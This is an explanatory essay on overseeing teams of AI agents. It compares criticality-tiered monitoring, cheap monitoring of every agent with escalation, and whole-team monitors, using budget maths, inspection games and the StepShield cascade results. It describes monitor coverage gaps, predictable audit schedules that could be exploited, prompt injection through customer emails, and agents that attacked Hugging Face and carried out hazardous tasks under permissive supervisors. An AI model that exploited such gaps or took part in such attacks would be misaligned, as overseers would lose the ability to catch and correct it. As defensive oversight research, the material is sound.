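# Monitoring teams of AI agents by criticality: how to allocate oversight and detect coordinated misbehaviour

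## Agent teams, monitors and criticality: the basic ideas

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages. It chooses each step itself until the job is done. Organisations have begun to run several agents on one job. An agent team is any group of agents that share a task, a workspace or a channel, even if nobody intended them to share it. The supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that together attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were an unintended team of this kind.

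A team of any size produces more text than its overseers can read. One response is to monitor by criticality, which means ranking the agents by the harm they could do and directing most of the oversight at those ranked highest. The debate between this and other approaches depends on a few terms, which are easiest to explain using a small team as an example.

### A team of three

A software company might, for example, use three agents. An engineer asks for a login bug to be fixed by the evening. The orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and hands out the parts, gives the repair to a coding agent and asks a summarising agent to search customer emails and bug reports for details. All three read from and write to a shared file store. Only the orchestrator has deployment rights, meaning it can put new code on the servers customers use.

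Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this layout a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates, and note that the delegates generally cannot see the full task. The summarising agent cannot tell that a release depends on its digest, and the coding agent cannot tell which stranger's email a line in the digest came from. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent, relying on that figure, places rush orders for 105,000. Because the purchasing agent did its own job correctly, Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Experiments with real teams have since found gaps of this kind.

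### What reaches a monitor, and what it can do

A monitor is a program, a model or a person that examines agents' behaviour and flags what looks wrong. Its view is the material it receives, which may be one action, one agent's trajectory (the full record of a run, with messages, reasoning, tool calls and results) or the records of several agents together.

The AI company Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a working monitor. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Willison (2026) noted the launch of an alternative, auto mode, on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to approve the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove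 the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and they remove tool results because hostile text usually enters through them.

They also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but this made it worse on their test set of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The classifier result is compatible with this, because an agent's messages to its user are different from the reasoning that precedes them. Anthropic treats monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complements, since an action can trip a rule even if the reasoning behind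 it is concealed, and reasoning can reveal the intent behind an action that looks harmless.

Auto mode's classifier checks actions at two points. The first check comes before an action runs. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the user. The second check comes when a sub-agent finishes. The classifier reviews the sub-agent's whole action history, but a flag at this stage only puts a warning at the top of the results.

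Of the two, only blocking can prevent the harm, but it delays every action it applies to, and the monitor has to decide without knowing what comes next. A later review can use the whole run, and it may be enough for a change that the company can undo, such as an edit to a file with a saved history. It comes too late for the orchestrator's deployment, because customers already have the code.

### Recall, false positives and coverage

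Two rates describe how well a monitor judges:

- recall = misbehaviour flagged ÷ all misbehaviour
- false positive rate = harmless behaviour flagged ÷ all harmless behaviour

On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for the full system. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the system missed 17% (a recall of 83%). With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to about 30%.

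Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is small. Suppose the three agents make 10,000 tool calls, ten of which are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the monitor would catch about eight of the ten and raise about forty false alarms, so a reviewer would see roughly five harmless calls for each harmful one. This ratio gets worse as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

Neither rate measures coverage, which is how much the monitor examines. People use the word for the share of agents, actions or records examined, and these shares can differ widely. Suppose the team takes 1,000 actions in a day, 900 of them reads and writes in the file store. The company monitors all three agents, but the monitor examines only the other 100 actions. Coverage is then 100% of agents but only 10% of actions. Coverage of records is lower still if the monitor receives only the commands, without the messages,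 reasoning and files around them.

Suppose a customer email recommends that the company switch off a login check. The summarising agent copies the recommendation into its digest, the coding agent follows it, and the orchestrator releases the result. Every step before the release is among the 900 file operations that the monitor skips. The monitor does examine the release, but the release is exactly what the engineer asked for. The change can therefore go unnoticed even though every agent is monitored.

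Auto mode has a similar gap by design. Its classifier doesn't check file reads, searches or edits inside the project folder, because checking each one would slow routine work and the user can inspect the edits later through version control. Anthropic covers part of this gap with a separate probe that scans tool results for planted instructions, and with the review of each sub-agent's history. Any monitor can catch only the harmful actions within its coverage. If 60% of a team's harmful actions fall within that coverage and the monitor recognises 83% of those, the company catches about half of the total.

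### Criticality, and where the idea comes from

Criticality is the harm an agent could cause, given its permissions, autonomy and reach, weighted by how likely that harm is. A criticality tier is a class of agents or actions that receive the same level of monitoring. In the example, the orchestrator seems to belong in the top tier because a single command from it can break the service for every customer. The summarising agent can only write text, but it could still cause harm by misleading whoever reads it.

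The idea is much older than AI agents. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, defines four safety integrity levels. An analyst chooses the level based on the gap between a hazard's risk without the protective function and the risk the operator can tolerate. Each higher level means about ten times more risk reduction. If a function acts only when something goes wrong, level 1 allows it to fail dangerously at most once in every ten times it is needed, and level 4 at most once in every 10,000.

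DO-178C, which aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software, grades software by the worst effect of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The grade determines how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who verifies a piece of work must not be the person who wrote it. The number requiring independence rises fifteenfold from level D to level A, from 2 to 30, while the total number of objectives nearly triples.

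The definition of criticality for agents is closer to IEC 61508, because both count likelihood as well as severity, but the two match only loosely. A shutdown valve has one function, which an analyst can study before installation. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the criticality level assigned to it may be wrong within hours.

### Supervision inside the team and monitoring outside it

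"Hierarchical" monitoring can mean two different things. One is that senior agents within the team supervise the others. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the word this way for systems where higher-level agents oversee or coordinate lower-level ones, as in a company's chain of command.

*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early example of a large agent team, ran about 590 agents in a simulated exercise in drafting national policy. Each agent kept a checklist of its own steps, an "admin" agent followed its group's progress, and a "boss" agent reviewed what the groups handed in. Wang and colleagues designed this supervision to improve the quality of the work, so the supervisors looked for code that would not run, missing parts, wrong formats and repeated tasks. Their list of failures also includes an agent refusing a task on safety grounds,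 in which case the admin agent tries to recruit other agents to finish it. An overseer worried about harm might have found that refusal the most useful signal in the run.

The other kind of hierarchy consists of monitors that don't take part in the task. Programs and models are at the bottom, with stronger models and people above them. In some designs, monitors that are cheap to run pass doubtful cases up in a cascade. All the monitors report to the company and take no instructions from the orchestrator.

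Supervision from inside the team is worth having when every agent is trying to do the job properly, although its most natural forms are weak. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No classifier could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal in the brief. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' classifiers than for a single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, and the teams tested the assembled product less often than single agents did.

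Review by the manager, review among the coders, and a rule that coders must take safety concerns to the manager all failed to close the gap reliably. The most effective measure was a written safety specification together with one coder who had authority over the safety of the whole system. But Srinivasan and colleagues used only cooperative agents, all from Anthropic's Claude family, so their result is good evidence about lapses of responsibility but not about a safety lead that is itself at fault.

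When a supervising agent is at fault, the agents below it are a poor safeguard. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of them when asked directly, and 61.2% when it worked under a more permissive model. Some of that rise may come from wording rather than rank, since the subordinate received only its supervisor's version of each task. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, full execution fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, mostly because the supervisor refused to pass tasks on. So a careful supervisor can make a team safer than a lone agent, but only while it stays careful.

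A bad instruction from the orchestrator also looks fully authorised inside a sub-agent because, as Anthropic notes, it takes the place of the user's message. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wanted.

Asking the orchestrator to check itself does not help much either. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same action twice, once in a fresh context and once as a continuation of the conversation in which they had produced it. The models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when they continued the conversation. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted malicious instruction. The bias came from judging within the same conversation, as merely telling a model that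 it had written the code had little effect. The bias was much weaker for other agents' work, so an orchestrator may still judge the coding agent's patch fairly, but it is less likely to judge its own decision to deploy fairly.

These are all reasons for the separation that DO-178C requires at its higher levels. But a monitor outside the team is not necessarily independent of it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to share vulnerabilities, so a monitor that runs on the orchestrator's model may miss the same problems the orchestrator does.

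### Three positions

Even with the check outside the team, someone must decide where to direct it. One view is that the most critical agents should be watched most closely, because a limited budget prevents the most harm where the likely harm is greatest. The company in the example would then assign its best monitor to the orchestrator and check the summarising agent only occasionally.

Another approach is to monitor every agent, because nobody can be sure beforehand which one will go wrong. All three would get the same inexpensive monitor, and a stronger model or a person would examine only the cases it flags.

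The last approach is to watch the whole team with a monitor that reads several agents' records together. Its defenders argue that some misbehaviour, like the email that turned into a digest, then a code change, then a release, looks innocent in each agent's record and becomes visible only when the records are read together.

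## The case for watching the most critical agents hardest

A monitor has to read an agent's work to judge it, and the company pays for that reading. A useful review also covers the steps that led to an action, because a command that deletes a folder could be routine tidying or sabotage depending on what came before. A language-model auditor can judge an action in that context, but *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) points out that auditing every action this way is costly. The cost also grows faster than the length of the run if the auditor rereads the record from the beginning at each step. For a run of 100 equally long steps, it would read about 5,000 steps' worth of text. Software can store and reuse some of that reading, but the people who review flagged cases can't.

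Potential harm varies much more between agents than workload does. In the team that fixes the login bug, all three agents are busy, but only the orchestrator can release code to customers. If the company divides its monitoring equally, two-thirds of it goes to the two agents that can't. Those two will also set off false alarms, and reviewers will spend time checking them even though neither agent could do much damage.

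Ranking agents by potential harm also avoids having to guess what a model intends. A configuration file lists each agent's permissions, so an engineer can check before the run starts which agents can deploy code, spend money or give orders to others. If the company then removes every permission that an agent's task doesn't need, a few agents will hold most of the remaining potential for harm, and the company can assign its best monitor to them.

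The cloud company AWS gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. It argues that if every action gets the same review, either routine work stalls or a dangerous decision receives too little attention. AWS offers no measurements to support this argument.

### Assigning the tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) sets out a detailed method for sorting agents into tiers. An assessor scores each agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions. The table paraphrases the two ends of each scale.

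| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No live oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or third parties |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The enterprise or the public |
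| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Orchestrates a fleet of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated data or the most valuable secrets |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing | Combines information across sessions or draws inferences |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

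A single score of 3 puts an agent in the high tier, and so does full autonomy, where the user can only observe. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in the medium tier, and only an agent that scores 1 throughout can go in the low tier. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, but under their rules it can't change the tier, because no agent can average 1.5 or more without scoring at least one 2. They didn't want a dangerous score to be hidden among low ones. One of their examples, a typical decision-support system, averages 1.42 but goes in the high tier because it may work with regulated data.

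The tier then determines the controls. Low-tier agents get documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The medium tier adds measures such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. For the high tier, Liu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, third-party validation and reports to regulators, and they suggest that some systems may need board approval.

Control authority is one of two dimensions that matter especially in a team. It is 1 for an agent that works alone, 2 for one that supervises others and 3 for one that orchestrates a fleet. An orchestrator deserves a high score even if it has no dangerous permissions of its own, because its sub-agents treat its instructions as authorised. Ying and colleagues' experiments support this, as GPT-5 carried out far more hazardous tasks under a permissive supervisor.

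Aggregation risk is the harm that can build up as an agent gathers information. One customer's complaint about the login bug reveals very little, but a digest of a thousand complaints could reveal which customers are still exposed to it. The summarising agent is therefore riskier than its permissions suggest. Both dimensions describe one agent at a time, so neither captures harm that several agents produce together.

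The framework is too coarse for deciding how to divide attention within a team. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its members, since an orchestrator can spread one agent's faults to the rest. That makes sense when a board is deciding whether to approve the system, but it would put all three agents in the example team in the same tier, which wouldn't help the company decide which of them to watch. They leave a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work.

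The tiers don't separate individual agents well either. When Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, four were in the high tier and none in the low one. If most agents are in the top tier, watching that tier hardest is almost the same as watching every agent hardest. The twelve scores hold more information than the tier. For example, an autonomous agent totalled 28 points and a decision-support system 17, but both are in the high tier.

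Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and captures an agent at only one moment. Their score for a transaction agent illustrates the subjectivity. They describe transaction agents as making purchases and payments, but give their example the lowest score for action authority, which is meant for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3 would have moved it from the medium tier to the high one. Such errors matter a great deal to an overseer who relies on tiers.

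Operators can make tiers finer by applying them to actions. AWS recommends three classes. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions with a notice to the operator, but it must get a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. In the example, the orchestrator could read files freely but would need approval to release code.

Experts from AI companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 similarly agreed that people should make decisions at defined points in an agent's work, and that the amount of oversight should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also favoured looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That only makes sense if somebody has been checking the agent's work, because otherwise a lack of recorded problems is little evidence of reliability.

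### Dividing the budget

Tiers put agents in order, but they don't determine how much more the top agent should get than the next. For that, the company needs to know how much harm it can prevent with each extra unit of monitoring. Let wᵢ be the harm it expects from agent i without monitoring, bᵢ the budget it spends on that agent, and rᵢ(bᵢ) the recall it gets for that budget. If a flag always comes in time to prevent the harm, the company's problem is to

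minimise Σ wᵢ(1 − rᵢ(bᵢ)), subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ B,

where B is the total budget and no bᵢ can be negative. Each term is the harm that gets past the monitor for one agent.

Suppose the last unit of budget spent on monitoring the orchestrator averts 5 units of harm, and the last unit spent on the coding agent averts 2. Moving a little money from the coding agent to the orchestrator would reduce total harm, so the original split wasn't the best. As more money moves, each extra unit spent on the orchestrator averts less harm, while each cut to the coding agent's monitoring removes more valuable checks, so the two figures converge. At the best split, the last unit spent on each monitored agent averts the same amount of harm. An agent gets no monitoring budget if even the first unit spent on it would avert less than that.

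As an example, suppose recall is r = 1 − e^(−b) for every agent. The first unit of budget then catches 63% of misbehaviour, and each further unit catches 63% of what is left. Suppose also that the expected harms are 1 for the orchestrator, 0.25 for the coding agent and 0.01 for the summarising agent, and that the total budget is 2.

With this recall curve, extra spending on an agent averts harm at a rate of w·e^(−b) per unit. Setting the rates for the orchestrator and the coding agent equal gives e^(−b₁) = 0.25·e^(−b₂), so the orchestrator's budget must exceed the coding agent's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Since the two budgets add up to 2, they are about 1.69 and 0.31. At those budgets, the rate for both agents is about 0.18. The summarising agent gets nothing because its rate is only 0.01 even before anything is spent on it.

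| Agent | Expected harm | Best budget | Recall | Harm left | Harm left with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 1.69 | 82% | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Coding agent | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Summarising agent | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.26 | 2 | | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The best split leaves 0.38 units of harm, compared with 0.65 when each agent gets a third of the budget. With equal shares, the company would need a budget of about 3.6 instead of 2 to do as well. The best split results in slightly more harm from the coding agent than equal shares would, but much less from the orchestrator. Under the best split, the summarising agent would get no monitoring until the total budget reached about 7.8.

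These gains depend on how unequal the expected harms are. If the same total of 1.26 is divided more evenly, as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.36, the best split leaves 0.64 and the equal split leaves 0.65, so ranking the agents is hardly worth the effort. Neither AWS nor Liu and colleagues measure how harm is distributed among agents in real teams, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain. It is probably large where only one agent has dangerous permissions and small where every agent has the same access.

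The most critical agent shouldn't always get the most monitoring budget. Each extra unit should go where it averts the most harm, which depends on how well the monitor works as well as on the stakes. Suppose the orchestrator's misbehaviour is so hard to recognise that the monitor's recall on it rises only a tenth as fast with budget. The first unit spent on the orchestrator then averts harm at a rate of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the coding agent, and the best split gives the two roughly equal shares. In that case, the company may get more protection from taking away the orchestrator's deployment rights than from watching it.

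### Why no tier should go unchecked

Leaving the summarising agent unmonitored is right only if its expected harm stays at 0.01 when nobody is watching. That is a fair assumption for accidents, but a poor one if the agent has learned which of its actions go unexamined, or if an outsider plants instructions in customer emails and notices which ones get through.

Suppose the 0.01 stands for a 2% chance of a harm of 0.5. If somebody exploits the gap in monitoring and the chance rises to 60%, the expected harm becomes 0.30. The total is then 0.67, slightly worse than with equal budgets, assuming that equal monitoring would have kept the chance at 2%. The agent would have become critical because the company judged that it wasn't and monitored it less.

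Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who gains from breaking a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the applications. A predictable plan fails because the inspectee cheats if the inspector never checks, and if the inspector always checks, the inspectee obeys, the checks find nothing, and the inspector is tempted to stop checking. The usual solution is to check at random.

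Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, calculate the rate for a simple game between two models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. In equilibrium, the point at which neither can gain by changing its own behaviour,

audit probability = gain from misbehaving ÷ loss when caught.

If misbehaving is worth 1 to the solver and a caught solver loses 10, the auditor has to check 10% of answers for the solver to gain nothing on average by misbehaving. This assumes that checks always catch misbehaviour. If they catch only 83% of it, as Anthropic's auto mode did on its small set of real cases, the auditor has to check about 12% of answers.

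How often the solver behaves well depends on the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, loses 1 for each check and loses another 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. Raising the loss per check to 4 lowers that to 50% but leaves the audit rate unchanged. A heavier penalty for the solver lets the auditor check less often but doesn't improve the solver's behaviour, because the auditor checks only while misbehaviour is common enough to make checking worthwhile.

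A company can avoid this trap by committing to random checks whether or not they turn anything up. *Recursive Inspection Games* finds that if the inspector can commit to its random plan, the inspectee obeys the law as long as inspections remain. This commitment is easy for software monitors because an engineer can set the sampling rate in advance and leave it alone. But if the company limits itself to twenty checks a month, an agent that knows all twenty have been used can misbehave without risking a check until the next month. The company can prevent this by giving every run its own small chance of being checked.

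Deterrence works only if the inspected party responds to penalties, and it isn't clear that deployed language models do. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" for a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't claim that a model consciously weighs rewards. They also found that the equilibrium isn't generally stable, so they let the rewards change during training. On programming tasks, this reduced false or unfounded answers from a small model by as much as 52%. The result concerns training, and a deployed model whose weights no longer change might not react to a higher audit rate, though a human attacker probably would.

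Random checks are useful even if they deter nobody, because they can catch repeated misbehaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The same arithmetic applies to a low-tier agent. If the company checks 2% of the agent's runs and recognises 83% of the misbehaviour in those it checks, it has a 57% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in fifty runs, but less than a 2% chance if the agent misbehaves only once. So a low rate of checking is acceptable only for agents that can't do serious damage in a single run.

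Checks can also reveal that a tier is wrong. The 0.01 for the summarising agent is an estimate, and nobody can correct it without examining some of the agent's work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a statistical version of this argument. The most efficient way to estimate how often agents fail is to audit each kind of case in proportion to how variable its results are, but never below a minimum probability. The minimum is needed because giving rare checks more weight corrects for their rarity, but no weighting can account for cases that had no chance of selection.

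The same paper warns against repeatedly checking a running estimate with an ordinary confidence interval. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 episodes, a 95% interval recalculated after every episode contained the true rate throughout in only about 54% of the series. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%. An overseer could easily make this mistake by watching a dashboard and moving an agent to a lower tier as soon as the numbers look good.

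In the worked example, reserving a minimum of 0.1 of the company's budget of 2 for the summarising agent raises the remaining harm only from 0.38 to 0.40, and it raises the chance of detecting that agent's misbehaviour from zero to about 10%. The company could use the 0.1 for a weak monitor that reads every run or a strong one that reads a random tenth of them. The strong monitor is probably better against someone looking for gaps, because a trick that exploits a weakness in the weak monitor would work every time.

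*BRA-Audit* (2026) avoids permanent gaps in a different way. Before each round of a team's work, its scheduler chooses a limited number of audits, favouring agents whose output reaches many others and agents that have gone many rounds without an audit. This suits errors that spread through a team. But somebody who knows the schedule may be able to predict the next audit, so it doesn't replace random checks.

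Most of this theory treats inspectees as independent. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes earlier work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on the closest classical problem, in which an inspector divides a fixed, continuously divisible resource among several independent inspectees. The 2015 paper then considers a large group in which each member's payoff depends on what the others do. Agents that share a file store look more like that group. The formula for dividing the budget is also weak here, because it adds up the harm from each agent as if agents did not affect each other's behaviour.

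### Changing the size of the team

So far the company has chosen only how to watch a fixed team, but it could also run fewer agents. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) examines this choice with a standard model from the economics of incentives. A designer employs identical agents that decide how many resources to put into a job. The designer can't see what each agent contributes, only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and the noise grows more than proportionally with team size. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus that depends on this measure, and dislikes uncertainty about its pay.

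Ray proves that the best team gets smaller when output becomes harder to measure, when effort becomes more burdensome for agents, or when agents become more averse to risk. Changing the team's size also reduces the need to change the bonus. Noisier measurement makes a strong bonus costly, because the designer has to compensate agents for the uncertainty, but a smaller team is easier to measure, which makes a strong bonus affordable again.

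The two effects cancel exactly if and only if the variance of the noise grows as a power of team size. If the variance grows with the square of team size, for example, the best bonus is always half the price of a unit of output. When the underlying noise doubles, the designer then cuts the team by about 29% and keeps the bonus the same.

Ray then adds a supervising agent that can reduce the noise at a cost. The exact cancellation still holds under the same condition, and the best team size falls as the cost of supervision rises. If the noise grows with the square of team size, hiring the supervisor is worthwhile only when the best team with one is more than twice as large as the best team without. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. This resembles assigning the strongest monitor to the most critical agent, but the reason is productivity, not safety.

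These results provide little evidence about tiers. All the agents in the main model are identical, so none is more critical than another, and Ray only conjectures that the findings about team size carry over to agents that differ. "Monitoring" here means measuring effort, so the model includes no misbehaviour to detect and no false alarms. The theorems also assume that agents respond to pay, which is doubtful for a language model following a prompt.

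Ray's broader point that team size is part of the oversight decision does apply to the worked example. If the company adds a second coding agent with an expected harm of 0.25 and keeps its budget at 2, the best possible split leaves 0.62 units of harm instead of 0.38. That increase of 0.24 is almost as large as the harm the new agent would do with no monitoring. A company that can't increase its monitoring should take this added harm into account when deciding whether to add another agent.

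### What the laboratories disclose

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its highest-risk workloads. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the leading laboratories divide their monitoring effort. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews what the laboratories have published about monitoring the agents they use internally. In this kind of monitoring, models examine transcripts after the agents have acted and pass suspicious ones to people. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything on this.

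Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of the harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, so the whole system's recall may be lower than the published figure. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had flagged independently. GovAI notes that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

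Without better figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate how much each extra unit of monitoring raises recall. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of transcripts from synthetic attacks reaches human review, and how long detection takes. It also recommends that they publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, which would show whether any type is unmonitored.

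## The case for watching every agent cheaply and escalating

To rank agents by criticality, a company must estimate before they start work how much harm each one will do. An engineer can read an agent's permissions from a configuration file, but the chance that it misbehaves also depends on what it encounters during the run. In the worked example, one hostile customer email could make the summarising agent far more dangerous than its estimate of 0.01 suggests.

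OpenAI had this problem with its own ranking. It had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, but the Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

Alternatively, the company can monitor every agent cheaply and use the results to decide where to add expensive monitoring. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a cheap monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. A flagged action then has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.011% for an action the monitor passes. This eighty-fold difference in risk is nearly as large as the hundredfold gap in expected harm between the orchestrator and the summarising agent. The company also gets new information at every step, based on what the agents are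 doing rather than on a forecast.

Suspicion and rank can work together. Sending an action to a stronger monitor is worthwhile if

chance that it is harmful × damage × stronger monitor's recall > cost of the stronger check.

An overseer can therefore escalate the orchestrator's release command on slight suspicion and require stronger suspicion before escalating a routine file edit. People who favour watching every agent can accept this kind of ranking, but they object to ranking any action so low that nobody checks it.

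### How a cascade works

Suppose the summarising agent is about to write its digest to the shared file store, and the digest includes the hostile email's advice to switch off a login check. A cheap monitor reads the digest and scores how suspicious it is. If the score is low, the agent carries on and the system logs the score. If the score is high, a stronger model reads the digest and the emails it summarises, and may block the write or call a person. Most actions wait only for the cheap check, so the extra delay and cost fall mainly on suspicious actions.

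Let c₁ be the cost per step of the cheap monitor, c₂ the cost of the strong one, and α the share of steps that the cheap monitor escalates. Let r₁ be the cheap monitor's recall and r₂ the strong monitor's recall on the misbehaviour it receives, with f₁ and f₂ as the matching false positive rates. Then

- cost per step = c₁ + αc₂
- recall = r₁ × r₂
- false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The cascade is cheaper than using the strong monitor everywhere as long as c₁ is less than (1 − α)c₂.

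The table applies these formulas to 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. Both monitors have 90% recall. The cheap one has a false positive rate of 10% and costs 0.01 units per action, and the strong one has a rate of 1% and costs 1 unit.

| Set-up | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 9 | 999 | 100 |
| Strong monitor alone | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cascade | 8.1 | 10 | 1,108 |

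The cascade costs about a ninth as much as the strong monitor alone and raises a tenth as many false alarms, but recall falls to 81%. Even a perfect strong monitor would raise it only to 90%, because the cheap monitor fails to pass on one in ten harmful actions. The whole system's recall cannot exceed the cheap monitor's, and each further stage that can dismiss a case lowers it again. Four stages that each pass on 95% of the misbehaviour they receive would catch about 81% of it.

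The usual remedy is to make the cheap monitor oversensitive. If it flagged 98% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones, the cascade would catch 8.8 of the ten, but its cost would rise from 1,108 to about 3,100. The strong monitor would also raise about thirty false alarms instead of ten. There may be even more, because the harmless actions it receives are those that look most like harmful ones, and its false positive rate on them is probably higher than its average.

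### A cascade that saved money and missed more

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on coding agents. The researchers had language models write 9,429 agent runs based on 127 incident patterns, which came from security databases, reports of AI failures and the researchers' own monitoring of agents. In each rogue run, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by copying out credentials or installing a backdoor. The researchers could therefore measure whether a monitor reacted and how soon.

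The cheap stage searched each step for 847 text patterns, at no cost, and scored its confidence that the step was rogue. It raised the alarm if the score was 0.80 or higher and let the step through if it was 0.40 or lower. It sent everything in between to a judge, the small language model GPT-4.1-mini, at $0.0003 per step.

The patterns resolved 74.2% of steps without a model call, so α, the escalated share, was 25.8%. Since c₁ was zero, the cost also fell by 74.2%, from $0.30 to about $0.077 per 1,000 steps. The escalated share hardly changed when the researchers raised the proportion of rogue runs from 1% to 20%. Most of the steps sent to the judge were harmless code that resembled an attack, so the cost depended mainly on how often ordinary work triggered the patterns.

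Felicia and colleagues measured accuracy on 216 runs built from incidents they had set aside. The "caught in time" figures in the table, calculated from their published rates, show the share of all rogue runs in which the alarm came within three steps of the first rogue step.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 20% |
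| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 85% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 30% |

The cascade caught fewer rogue runs than either of its parts did alone, because of the two thresholds. The judge on its own missed only 4.6% of rogue runs. If it gave the same verdicts inside the cascade, then in at least 19 of the 24 percentage points of rogue runs that the cascade missed, the patterns had cleared a step the judge would have flagged. The patterns also produced at least 39 of the 44 percentage points of false alarms. The simple formula multiplies f₁ by f₂ because it assumes that every alarm has to pass both monitors, but here the patterns could raise an alarm without the judge.

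The cascade saves $2.23 over 10,000 steps, which is about 790 runs at the average length in the data. If nearly all of those runs are harmless, the cascade raises about 350 false alarms, compared with about 44 for the judge alone. Paying people to read the roughly 300 extra alarms would cost far more than the cascade saves.

These error rates depend heavily on the test set, though. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, which shared its incident templates with the data behind the patterns, the order of the false positive rates reversed, with 36.4% for the judge, 25.8% for the cascade and 18.6% for the patterns. The judge's recall there was only 62%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because its templates were new to every monitor, but the difference is so large that neither set can reliably predict error rates in a real deployment. The monitors ranked the same by timing on both sets,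 with the judge best and the patterns worst.

The runs were also short, at 3 to 20 steps, and every monitor reacted later in the longer ones. Models wrote all of the runs. The 74.2% saving comes from a different and larger set than the accuracy figures, though both are for the same design.

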